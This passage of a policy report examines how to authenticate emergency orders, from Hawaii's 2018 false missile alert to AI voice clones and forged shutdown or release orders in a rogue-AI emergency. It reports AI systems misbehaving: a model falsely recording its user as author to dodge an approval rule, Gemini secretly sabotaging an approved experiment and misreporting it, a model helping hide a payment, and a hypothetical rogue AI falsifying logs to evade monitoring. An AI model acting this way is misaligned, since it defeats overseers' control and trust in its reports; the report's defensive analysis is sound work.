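The investigators could not interview the officer, so they did not decide whether this account was true. The state's own investigation, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), found that everyone else in the room had clearly heard the word "exercise". Whether the officer believed in the missile or clicked on the wrong line made no difference to the alert system, because the alert came from an approved sender with the power to issue it.

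### Why the correction took 38 minutes

The staff knew almost immediately that the alert was false. The FCC's timeline shows how long they took to tell the public through the same system. The state's timeline differs by about a minute in places.

| Time | Minutes after the alert | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07 | 0 | The officer sent the alert |
| 8:08 | 1 | The officer's own phone sounded, and the staff realised the alert was live |
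| 8:12 | 5 | The agency cancelled further transmission |
| 8:20 | 13 | The agency posted on social media that there was no threat |
| 8:27 | 20 | Staff met to discuss how to send a correction |
| 8:30 | 23 | The agency called FEMA for advice |
| 8:31 | 24 | An official logged in to write the correction |
| 8:45 | 38 | The agency sent the correction to phones and broadcasters |

The cancellation at 8:12 was an instruction to carriers and stations to stop repeating the alert. This was useful because some carriers repeat alerts for people who arrive in the area or turn on their phones later. But a cancellation does not remove the alert from phones that have already displayed it or send an all-clear, so people who had taken shelter received no new information.

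The next gap was the longest. For 15 minutes the staff, who had no procedure for a false alert, telephoned counties and broadcasters and answered calls from the public, which jammed the lines. The governor learned at 8:09 that the alert was false but did not say so on Twitter until 8:24, because he didn't know the password that protected his account from impostors.

Oliveira found that the agency mistakenly believed it had to consult FEMA before sending the correction. The consultation probably caused only a short delay. Staff reached FEMA on their second attempt, and everyone on the call agreed within 45 seconds that they could use the type of message they had chosen. Only four minutes passed between the meeting and the login, though the belief may also have discouraged staff from acting earlier. Writing and sending the correction took another 14 minutes, and a prepared message would presumably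 have saved most of that time.

Poor preparation was the bigger failure. The agency had practised its missile checklist 26 times, but the checklist had no step for withdrawing a false alert. The agency's planning staff had already seen the need for an all-clear message, and Oliveira concluded that developing one in the two months before the alert would have prevented the delay.

The agency installed a faster way to cancel alerts that same day and wrote a template for corrections. By 24 January it had added an all-clear option to the software's menu. It also decided that two officers must validate every alert and test, and that supervisors must hear about drills in advance. It asked the software's supplier to separate tests more clearly from live alerts. It now understands that it can issue a correction on its own authority. These changes address the main causes the investigators identified,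 though the correction template will save time only if the staff on duty have practised using it.

Other states had similar gaps. According to KSL's *Hawaii's false missile alert leads to new recommendations*, Georgia once sent a confusing message about a civil emergency when it meant to warn of a winter storm, and its software could not cancel the message.

### Withdrawing an emergency order

An authority that can issue an emergency order within minutes should be able to withdraw it just as quickly. Otherwise, a company that obeys a mistaken shutdown order may keep a service offline for hours while officials work out who can withdraw the order. The authority should settle how withdrawal works when it designs the order, and drills should continue until staff have sent the withdrawal and the recipient has authenticated it.

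A fast withdrawal also has to be authenticated, because a false all-clear during a real missile attack on Hawaii would bring people out of shelter. McGinnis said the FCC would recommend that authorities correct a false alert over the same systems they used to send it, as well as by other means. This reaches the same people and puts the correction through the same authentication as the alert. Hawaii's first public correction was a social media post, so people had to decide whether to believe it over an official alert that said it was not a drill.

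A release order should also identify the order it ends. In the Common Alerting Protocol, a cancellation refers to the message it cancels. A signed release order could likewise cite the shutdown order's serial number, so that an impostor could not reuse an old release to end a new shutdown. The release should specify exactly what the recipient must or may do, since Hawaii's cancellation stopped the alert from being repeated but left people in their shelters. For a data centre, "withdrawn" might mean that staff may restart the machines, or only that they no longer have to shut them down.

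Withdrawing an order can't depend on the person who gave it. When a colleague told the Hawaii officer to cancel the alert, the officer did not respond, and another employee took over the mouse. An authority therefore needs deputies who can sign a release. Each deputy adds an account that an impostor could compromise, though requiring approval from several people would reduce that risk.

A forged order to a company can be harder to detect than a mistaken public alert. Hawaii's staff discovered their mistake within a minute because the alert reached their own phones. A forged order reaches only the company, so the official it names may never find out unless the company confirms the order with the authority.

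A company that receives an emergency order can also call the issuing authority to confirm it. A million people can't do the same with a public alert, as the jammed lines in Hawaii showed, so they depend on checks that others made before it was sent. A network operator usually has only one authority to call, and it has less reason than a radio station to let a machine carry out an order before anyone has read it.

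The harm from waiting also differs. In Hawaii, every minute without a correction prolonged the fear, but people could leave shelter once they believed the correction. A correction can't undo a disclosure of data, and engineers may need hours to restart a network. Taking 38 minutes to verify a release order is usually safer than obeying it immediately if the order would reconnect an infected machine, but it may not be if the order would restore a city's mobile service.

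## Impersonation by AI

None of the forgers described so far is known to have needed AI. Most of them wrote from stolen accounts or copied real documents, and Verizon gave a woman's phone records to a man whose warrant was badly formatted. AI can still make impersonation easier and more convincing. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is strongest for voice imitation and written persuasion, and there is little evidence about forged police orders.

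### The imitation of Marco Rubio

In mid-June 2025, someone opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, in the name of Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* reports that the impostor contacted at least five people outside the State Department, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. The department believed that the impostor had generated the messages with AI and probably wanted access to information or accounts.

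There is no public evidence that the AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio deceived anybody. An official called the hoaxes unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated" (Lee, 2025, *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*). The official spoke anonymously and the department did not name the recipients, so outsiders can't check this. The account's display name looked like a State Department email address, but Signal users choose their own display names, so it didn't show who the sender was. A foreign minister's staff could have exposed the impostor by calling the department's published number.

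Lee also describes an earlier case in which someone impersonated Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The impostor seemed to have obtained the contacts from her personal phone. Some people who answered heard a voice like hers, which may have been AI-generated, but the calls did not come from her number. The contact list may have helped the impostor more than the voice did, since it showed who would expect to hear from her.

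In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors had since April been posing as senior US officials in texts and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the targets were current or former senior officials. The impostors wanted to get into personal accounts, which they could use to approach the owners' colleagues. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), published that December, traced the activity back to 2023 and also listed officials' relatives and acquaintances as targets. It reported that the impostors asked for login codes, copies of passports, money and introductions to other people.

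Neither warning gives the number of people deceived. *Malicious actors use AI to pose as senior US officials, FBI says* (Vicens, 2025) reported that the bureau did not immediately say how many people had even received a message. The FBI's figures of nearly 61,000 complaints and over $1.6 billion in losses do not separate AI from other methods of impersonating officials. The FBI says AI lets scammers appear as officials on video calls. Other scammers achieve the same effect with fake police uniforms and mock government offices, which cost far more to set up than a video filter.

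### Recognising a cloned voice

A voice clone is a synthetic copy of a particular person's voice, which software can make from a short recording. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested 604 listeners using clones of 220 people's voices. One group judged whether two clips came from the same person, and the other judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) tested 1,290 listeners on the first of these tasks, using recordings and clones of 100 public figures. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people listened to scam calls. Half the calls used AI voices that did not imitate anyone in particular.

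| Experiment | Listeners | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 304 | Same person? | Yes for about 80% of pairs of a clone and its real speaker |
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | Real or AI? | Listeners spotted 60.8% of clones and mistook 32.6% of real clips for AI |
| Tang and Groh | 1,290 | Same person? | Yes in 59% of judgments of a clone and its real speaker, and in 69% for two real recordings of one speaker |
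| Bhatti and colleagues | 22 | Real or AI? | 37.5% of answers correct |

The 69% matters as much as the 59%. Suppose a reviewer compared a caller's voice with a recording of the official and judged as these listeners did. The reviewer would accept 59% of clones and reject 31% of genuine callers. The index d′, which Lyu and colleagues used to measure how well people told fraudulent messages from genuine ones, gives a sense of how little the reviewer would gain:

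d′ = z(0.69) − z(0.59) ≈ 0.50 − 0.23 = 0.27

A score of zero means guessing. Tang and Groh's listeners were judging who was speaking, not looking for fakes. The group looking for fakes in Barrington and colleagues' experiment scored about 0.7, while hurried readers of fraudulent messages scored 1.70. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but a voice seems to be a much poorer guide to authenticity than a written message.

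The gap between 80% and 59% may come from differences in the recordings. Barrington and colleagues' speakers recorded all their clips for one project, while Tang and Groh took theirs from separate interviews and podcasts, where the microphone and room would vary. A call from an official in a car or a crisis room is closer to Tang and Groh's recordings.

Bhatti and colleagues' result is the most alarming but the least reliable. Their listeners scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and most of them mistook five of the eight human clips for AI. The study used only two human speakers and two AI voices, so the result may reflect those particular voices more than people's general ability to tell human speech from AI. The study does suggest why listeners make mistakes. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, but the researchers had written the same hesitations into both sets of scripts.

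In experiments with 50 listeners each, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues found that voice clones can sound as real as human voices (*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, 2025). They had removed breaths and hesitations from both the human and synthetic recordings, which may have made the human voices harder to recognise as real.

These listeners were all volunteers judging recordings. None worked on a response team, and none could ask the speaker a question or call anyone to check. Training might not help such a team much either. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that a brief course changed how listeners' brains responded to AI speech but did not make them better at identifying it. A longer course might do better.

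For most emergency orders, the clerk has never heard the officer's voice, so any confident caller would sound equally plausible with or without AI. A cloned voice helps a forger most when the recipient knows the official, for example a network manager who speaks to the same ministry every month. Tang and Groh cite research showing that people judge familiar voices better, so the manager may notice a poor clone. But a good clone, unlike a stranger's voice, would give the manager a reason to skip calling back to check.

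*Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* reports that automatic speaker identification performs substantially worse on cloned voices. Advice to the public has a similar problem. The FBI tells people to listen closely to a caller's tone, but admits that clones can sound nearly identical to the real person. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Cyber officials warn Canadians of malicious campaign to impersonate high-profile public figures* (2025) recommends listening for a flat tone or choppy sentences. An odd voice is a good reason to hang up, but a normal voice is not evidence that the caller is genuine. Both agencies also advise verifying the caller's identity through contact details the recipient already trusts or finds independently, which is much better advice.

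People who know each other can expose an impostor by asking a personal question. ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones* mentions a Ferrari executive who stopped one this way in 2024. A clerk can't check an unknown detective's identity this way because they have no shared memories.

### Persuasion in text conversations

A forged order often comes with a conversation, in which the impostor answers questions and presses for a decision. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first published in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested how well AI persuades people in text conversations. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy on a scale of 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The AI moved ratings 4.6 points further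 than elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while a conversation with a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters coached with the help of the AI that beat them. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

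These results apply only partly to a response team. The participants were free to change their minds and had little to lose, whereas a reviewer has a procedure and may have to answer for breaking it. The experiments did not test whether an AI could talk trained staff out of a callback. Persuasion matters most where the rules leave room for judgment. For example, US law lets a company disclose data if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency, and staff must decide what to do if the agency doesn't answer the phone.

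A company can reduce the AI's advantage by taking requests on a form with short fields. This would not remove the advantage, because an AI writing at human length was still as persuasive as the coached debaters. The company could also keep the person who decides on a request from communicating with the requester. Hackenburg and colleagues note that authentication and verification systems may keep a persuasive AI from reaching its targets. They also found that the effect on attitudes shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but an impostor only needs the reviewer to stay convinced until the company sends the data.

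### Document review and callbacks

AI weakens document review more than most other checks, because much of that review is looking for mistakes. A forger with a good language model could probably have corrected the layout of the warrant sent to Verizon and added the missing form. But the model could not have put the warrant in the court's files or the invented detective on the Cary police staff. Reviewers should give less weight to how a document reads and more to facts that someone outside the company can confirm.

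The same applies to explanations of the emergency, like the one Microsoft requires. A reviewer can still check whether the data would help in the situation described, but AI makes it easier to invent a situation in which it would.

Developers train their models to refuse to help with fraud, with mixed results. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a simulation as the assistant of a dishonest company founder. In one run, the model sent an investor a notice that left out a suspicious payment to the founder, and later removed the payment from a company record. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite board minutes to show that the board had approved the payment. In another run, it recognised the problem earlier and refused to send the notice. A forger whose request is refused can try again or use another model.

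Callbacks resist impersonation much better. A perfect imitation of a police chief on an incoming call does not change who answers when the company rings the police station's published number. But AI could strain callbacks by increasing the number of requests. If it let forgers add 400 requests a day to the 200 or so that Verizon already receives, calling back on all of them would take between 12 and 13 eight-hour shifts instead of just over four. Police switchboards would have to answer the extra calls too, and tired company staff may start skipping callbacks. No such flood is known, and a company could limit one by capping requests from new senders.

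### Accounts and digital signatures

AI may help forgers of emergency orders most by giving them access to official accounts. Discord and Revolut accepted forged requests because the messages came from genuine official accounts, and the impostors in the FBI's warnings were also seeking access to accounts. A forger gains more by using a cloned voice to persuade an officer to read out a login code than by using it to try to persuade a phone company directly.

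The most capable models could also help an intruder break into a police email account without deceiving anyone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. A small police department's mail server is probably less well protected than those systems. OpenAI has added safeguards against this use, and Anthropic judges that breaking its own cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". No documented forged data request has been traced to an account that an AI broke into.

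A physical security key would stop an impostor who has tricked an officer into revealing a password and a login code, but not an intruder who has taken over the mail server. The company receiving the order could still detect the forgery by calling the officer.

A cloned voice or fluent writing can't forge a digital signature, because the recipient's software checks the signature mathematically. An AI would have to find a flaw in the mathematics or obtain the secret key. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for signatures meant to resist quantum computers. Its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found the attack in 60 hours at a usage cost of about $100,000. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding it.

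The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. If a key was meant to take 2¹²⁸ steps to break, half that strength means 2⁶⁴ steps, roughly 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK was still a candidate under review, and its designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so no signed order was ever at risk.

In late November Anthropic published more results from an internal model, this time on lattice cryptography, the family of methods behind several quantum-resistant standards. On 3 December NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. A panel of cryptographers agreed that the main attack did not break the standards, though the panel expected the attack to improve. The Record, a security news site, reported that US officials had urged a faster switch to quantum-resistant methods that week because of separate, unpublished discoveries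 about cryptography now in use. The officials saw no immediate and widespread threat.

NIST's confidence is good evidence that its current standards withstand the published attacks, but not that they would withstand attacks nobody has found yet. Authorities that sign emergency orders should be able to replace a signature scheme quickly, and companies should keep using callbacks to verify orders that would do serious harm if forged. For now, an impostor would probably find it easier to steal an official's key or take over a computer that signs automatically than to break the signature scheme.

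### AI systems acting on their own

In all these cases, a person decides to deceive and uses AI as a tool. An AI system might also impersonate someone without being asked, for instance to get around a rule that blocks its assigned task. The evidence for this comes mostly from developers' own tests and from system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks.

The nearest case to impersonation involves Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic released in 2026. A user asked it to help get a software change accepted. The change needed two approvals because an AI had written it. The model tried to record the user as the author, which would have cut the requirement to one, but a permission check blocked it. The model had saved the idea in its notes during earlier work, so this was more than a passing error. The deception was small, but like a forged order, it was meant to satisfy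 a rule about who may authorise what by using a false name.

Lynch and colleagues found false records in their simulations too. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment, but its team decided to run it. Gemini secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs, and in some of those it reported that the approved work had gone ahead normally. One other model did something similar once, and the remaining ten never did in 200 runs. The researchers had searched for situations that would produce such behaviour, and Gemini remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, so the figures can't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

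Newer models may behave better. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. The safety overview in the model's system card lists making unauthorised transactions and bypassing controls among the actions that became less likely. Impersonation isn't on the list, so it is unclear how far the improvement extends to it.

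Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Breaking into a system is different from posing as an official, but a model that can get into another organisation's network could gain the use of a genuine account there.

There is no public record of an AI sending a forged emergency order on its own initiative. If one did, a callback to the official it impersonated would expose the forgery as easily as it would a criminal's, because the official would know nothing about the order. An AI agent working inside a police force or ministry would be harder to catch. Its messages would come from a real account and might carry a valid signature if the agent could use the signing key. The police force or ministry could give each agent its own account, visibly different from any official's, and require an official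 to approve every emergency order on a separate device that the agent can't access.

AI systems may also receive orders. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's system card for those models, reports that a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1 is accepting unverifiable claims of authorisation. A company that lets such a model screen police requests would need to make it wait for a check that no explanation can replace, such as a person calling the agency.

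## Fake shutdown and release instructions in an AI emergency

Suppose an AI system escapes its operator's control and starts hacking hospitals and power companies. Copies of it may be running on rented computers in several countries. Governments trying to stop it have to contact cloud companies, network carriers and AI developers, some of which have never heard from them before. Each company has to decide within minutes whether an order is genuine. A criminal, a hostile state or the AI system itself could exploit the rush by sending false orders.

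No forged order to shut down or release an AI system is publicly known. Concern about one is based on forgeries of other kinds of orders and on what a real response to an AI emergency would involve.

### Who would have to act

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes an emergency of moderate size. A mid-sized firm licenses an AI model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased machines in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the adapted system breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new logins for itself and feeds the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's developer can't stop it because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted system or the machines.

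The authorities would then have to turn to other companies. Colgan and colleagues rank the possible measures, with the most disruptive last.

| Measure | Who carries it out | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the system | The developer or the firm using the model | The system hides what it is doing |
| Disconnecting it and cancelling its logins | The developer or cloud provider | It has logins that nobody knows about |
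| Shutting down the model | The developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Shutting down the facility | The data centre operator | The operator refuses, doesn't answer or is itself compromised |
| Forcing a disconnection from the internet | Carriers and internet exchanges | A single missed connection keeps the system online |
| Cutting the electricity | The power company, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the machines running |

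Officials first have to work out which of these companies to call. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) lists what they need to know: where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, how to reach them, and how to verify that the measure worked. An authority that collects the companies' night-time contacts for this purpose could give them its own contacts at the same time. Each side could then authenticate the other, and a company that received an order could call back on a number it already had.

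### What governments could order by late 2026

In about June 2026, the US Commerce Department used its existing export control powers to temporarily block access to Anthropic's new models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Because the block was temporary, using this power involved restoring access as well as cutting it off.

Other existing powers are slower. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to a rogue AI system. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court.

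Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a faster route in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or restrict a model after certain incidents, including a loss of control. The Secretary would act through the director of CISA, the agency that would probably run the mobile shutdown procedure today. The bill applies to companies that earned at least $500 million from AI in the previous year, so it would not cover the mid-sized firm in Colgan's scenario unless the department widened the definition.

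A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. It would also have to confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order. If it sent the confirmation to a contact it already had, the department would learn of the forged order, but only after the shutdown.

Fines for violating an order could reach $20 million a day, which might frighten a company into obeying before checking that the order is real. But the bill sets no deadline in hours for the shutdown itself, and the department could fine a company only after a hearing, at which it would have to consider good-faith efforts to comply. A ten-minute callback to verify the order is therefore very unlikely to lead to a $20 million fine.

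The bill contains no rule on how a company should authenticate an order or how the department would lift one. The department could cover both in the voluntary shutdown standards that the bill would require it to publish within 180 days.

Other proposals were less advanced. In September, Senator John Kennedy failed to win the Senate's unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). The same month, California's governor signed an executive order that asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). The resulting recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to develop verified protocols for carrying it out (Governor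 of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

California already requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state and the developers could agree to use the same contacts for callbacks.

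In Britain, Alex Sobel's amendment to a cybersecurity bill would give ministers a last-resort power to shut down data centres or the AI systems running in them. Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net", according to IT Pro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Hale (2026) reported in September that the government had rejected calls for a kill switch (*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*).

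There are many proposals but little settled law, so a company would struggle to check whether the sender of an order was authorised to give it. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who may order a shutdown, what it would switch off and when it would be justified.

A government might prefer a measure that it could carry out without contacting anybody. In a RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three extreme options against an AI system that had spread around the world: an electromagnetic pulse high above the ground, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI sent to fight the rogue system. Vermeer focused on options that one actor could, in principle, use alone and at short notice.

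Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports that the study found none of the three options reliable and warned of catastrophic collateral damage. If that is right, a government that can't act effectively alone would have to coordinate with other governments and with companies, and they would all need a way to authenticate each other's orders.

### A false shutdown of defenders or bystanders

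A false shutdown order could cut off tools that people need to fight the AI system. Security teams often depend on the same cloud companies as everyone else, and a team that uses an AI model to find and repair flaws would lose that model if its developer obeyed the order. A shutdown would also harm bystanders. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that it could disrupt daily work around the world, and advises organisations to plan for one.

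The closest documented weakness is that some hosts will disconnect Tor servers over honest complaints based on fabricated traffic. In an AI emergency, planted evidence could lead an honest agency to order the wrong machines offline, and calling the agency back would only confirm that it issued the order.

A cloud company therefore needs to compare an order with what it can see on its own network. If an agency reports that a server is attacking a hospital, the company can check whether the server sent any such traffic. The company's own records may also be false, since the system in Colgan's scenario falsified logs, so the company should check the traffic with equipment that the suspect system can't control, such as a network switch outside the customer's machines.

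A narrow measure limits the damage if a forged order gets past the check. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that a network operator can block one address or many, and that a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the department would have to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model, restrict what it can do, or move essential services to a backup. A forged order to slow a model would do much less harm than one to switch it off.

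### A false release

A false release order could undo hours of containment in minutes if the system copied itself elsewhere as soon as one company reconnected it.

False releases also benefit from numbers in a way that false shutdowns usually don't. Suppose 20 carriers have disconnected a system, and each has a 95% chance of recognising a forged release order. If their chances are independent, the chance that all 20 recognise it is

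0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

This leaves a 64% chance that at least one carrier reconnects the system, and one may be enough. A false shutdown order that deceived one carrier out of 20 would do far less harm.

In 2018, Hawaii was slow to correct its false missile alert because staff had practised sending an alert but not withdrawing it. A company that has practised only shutdowns has a similar weakness. It won't know what a genuine release instruction should look like, so it will have little to compare a forged one with.

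The remedy is to agree on the release procedure before it is needed. When an authority confirms a shutdown order in a callback, it can also tell the company which office will end the shutdown and which second official will confirm the release. Sending every release through a single authenticating body would help, because 20 carriers would no longer each have to judge whether a release is genuine. But a mistake by that body would affect all of them, so carriers should reconnect one at a time and watch for trouble before the next one follows.

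### False messages that cast doubt on genuine orders

Even if nobody obeys a false order, an impostor could make a carrier delay a shutdown by telling it that the genuine order was forged.

Officials may already be confused when a forged order arrives. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which people playing senior US security officials responded to a global cyberattack. About a week into the game, a scripted update attributed the attack to uncontrolled AI agents. Establishing who was behind the attack emerged as a key need for an international response. In a similar crisis, two real agencies might well give a carrier conflicting accounts, and a false denial could look like another disagreement between them.

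False messages have already made some recipients less willing to listen. One network operator discarded all mail from networks that never answered his questions. A carrier that had received three fake shutdown orders in a morning might discard a fourth, even if it were real.

Companies can protect themselves by authenticating any claim that an order is forged, just as they would authenticate an order. A carrier that has confirmed a shutdown order by callback should not abandon it because of an unconfirmed email. The authority could also keep a signed list of orders in force, which companies could check through an existing login. When it warns about a forgery, it should identify the false message by number or time of arrival, because a general warning that fake orders are circulating would make staff suspicious of genuine orders too.

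### Too many messages to check

A flood of forged orders could delay a genuine one even if staff recognised every forgery. If a cloud company had six people on duty and each needed five minutes to check an order, they could check 72 an hour, so 500 messages would take them almost seven hours. A genuine order at a random place in the queue would wait about three and a half hours on average.

An AI emergency could also jam the phone lines without any impostor, as Hawaii's false alert did, because worried customers and officials would all call the same few companies.

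The company can give priority to senders it has registered in advance. If only a dozen authorities may order a shutdown, their messages can go to a separate desk with its own phone line, while other messages wait. The company can also check many orders with one callback. If it receives 40 orders in an agency's name, an official there can say which are real, even if the orders came from the agency's own compromised account.

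A strict rule would fail, though, if the first genuine warning came from an unexpected source, such as a small foreign agency or a university researcher, so someone still has to skim the ordinary queue for evidence the company can verify itself. A foreign agency could also ask the authority in the company's own country to forward the order, as long as this didn't take hours.

### A shutdown order and a release order at one cloud operator

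A fictional example shows how the checks might fit together. At 2:10 one morning, the duty manager at a company called Harbour Cloud receives an order in the name of the national cyber agency to disconnect 40 servers. The order says a rogue AI system is running on them. At 3:15 a second message says the incident is over and instructs Harbour to reconnect everything. Under Harbour's procedure, staff handle the two messages differently.

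| What staff establish | Before a shutdown | Before a release |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent the order | Callback while engineers prepare | Callback, with confirmation from a second official |
| Whether the sender is authorised | The agency may order a stop | The agency or its named successor is in charge of this shutdown |
| Whether the facts fit | The servers behave as the order describes | Someone has found and removed the cause |
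| Who could be harmed | Customers who depend on the servers | Anyone the system could reach if it is still running |
| What to do if nobody answers | Disconnect in a way Harbour can reverse, and spare essential services | Keep the servers disconnected |

The manager calls the agency on the number in Harbour's own records, and nobody answers. Meanwhile, an engineer sees 37 of the servers sending thousands of login attempts to outside companies. The attempts fit the order but don't prove that the agency sent it. The other three servers run a hospital's appointment system and look normal.

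At 2:20 Harbour disconnects the 37 servers from the internet but leaves them switched on, so that staff can reconnect them quickly if the order is false and investigators can still examine what was running if it is genuine. Harbour lets the other three communicate only with the hospital. At 2:35 the manager reaches the duty officer, who confirms the order. Harbour then restores the appointment system from a backup onto clean machines and disconnects the last three servers.

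The release order at 3:15 comes from the same address as the first message and includes its serial number. Neither detail is strong evidence that the order is real, because someone who controlled the agency's account could have read the first order and replied from it. The manager calls again, asks for the official in charge of the incident, and learns that the agency has not ended it. Harbour keeps the servers offline. The agency warns every other company that received the shutdown order, since the false release may have reached them too.

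If Harbour had trusted the second message because the first was genuine, it would have ended the containment after 55 minutes. This would be a natural mistake, because staff who have just confirmed one order from an agency are likely to assume that the next message also comes from that agency.

The two defaults differ because the mistakes have different costs. Let p be the chance that an order is forged, F the harm from obeying a forged order before the callback is complete, and D the harm from delaying a genuine one until then. Acting first does less expected harm when

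pF < (1 − p)D, which is the same as p < D / (D + F)

Suppose that wrongly disconnecting the 37 servers would cost $100,000, and that leaving a real rogue system online during the check would cost $900,000. The threshold is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%, so Harbour should disconnect them unless it is more than 90% sure that the order is forged. For the release, suppose another short wait would cost $100,000 but reconnecting a live rogue system would cost $9.9 million. The threshold is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 9.9), or 1%, so Harbour should reconnect the servers only if the chance that the release is forged is below 1%, and it can hardly be that sure of an unconfirmed email during an emergency.

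The default for a shutdown would change if the order covered the whole data centre. If a wrongful shutdown cost $8.1 million and delay still cost $900,000, the threshold would be only 10%, and Harbour should probably finish the callback first. Nobody could estimate such figures accurately at two in the morning, so companies have good reason to choose their defaults beforehand.

### Stop orders given to an AI system

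An instruction to stop may also go directly to the AI system. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that requires its own models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans a revision to guide development from 2027. The draft fits the company's stated aim, described in Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*, of building subordinate and controllable AI.

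It is sensible to require a model to accept shutdown, but that requirement doesn't settle who can order it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026). A model that receives the words "I am authorised to stop you" has no more evidence of authority than a night clerk who receives an email signed by a police officer. The words might come from a web page or document that the model is processing for someone else.

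For most shutdowns, the model doesn't need to judge whether the instruction is genuine, because the operator can put that check in separate control software. An employee logs in with a physical security key, and the software confirms that this employee may stop this system, then ends the program or disconnects the machine. The model only has to avoid interfering. This also works if the model is malfunctioning, as long as it can't access the control software.

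Letting the model judge whether a shutdown instruction is authorized would be riskier, because it would give the model a ready excuse to keep running. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, interfering with a "lawful instruction to shut down" counts as an incident that can trigger a government order. Resisting a forged instruction would not meet that definition, but investigators might struggle to tell sincere doubt from an excuse. It is safer to forbid the model from interfering with any shutdown instruction and rely on the control software to block impostors.

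Requests to stop that arrive as ordinary text need a different rule. A model drafting a report can pause when anyone asks and have its operator confirm, since little is lost. But if a model defending a hospital's network paused for every stranger, an attacker could easily switch off the defence. That model could instead pass the request to a person at once and continue until that person decides. The person still needs a way to stop the model without its cooperation.

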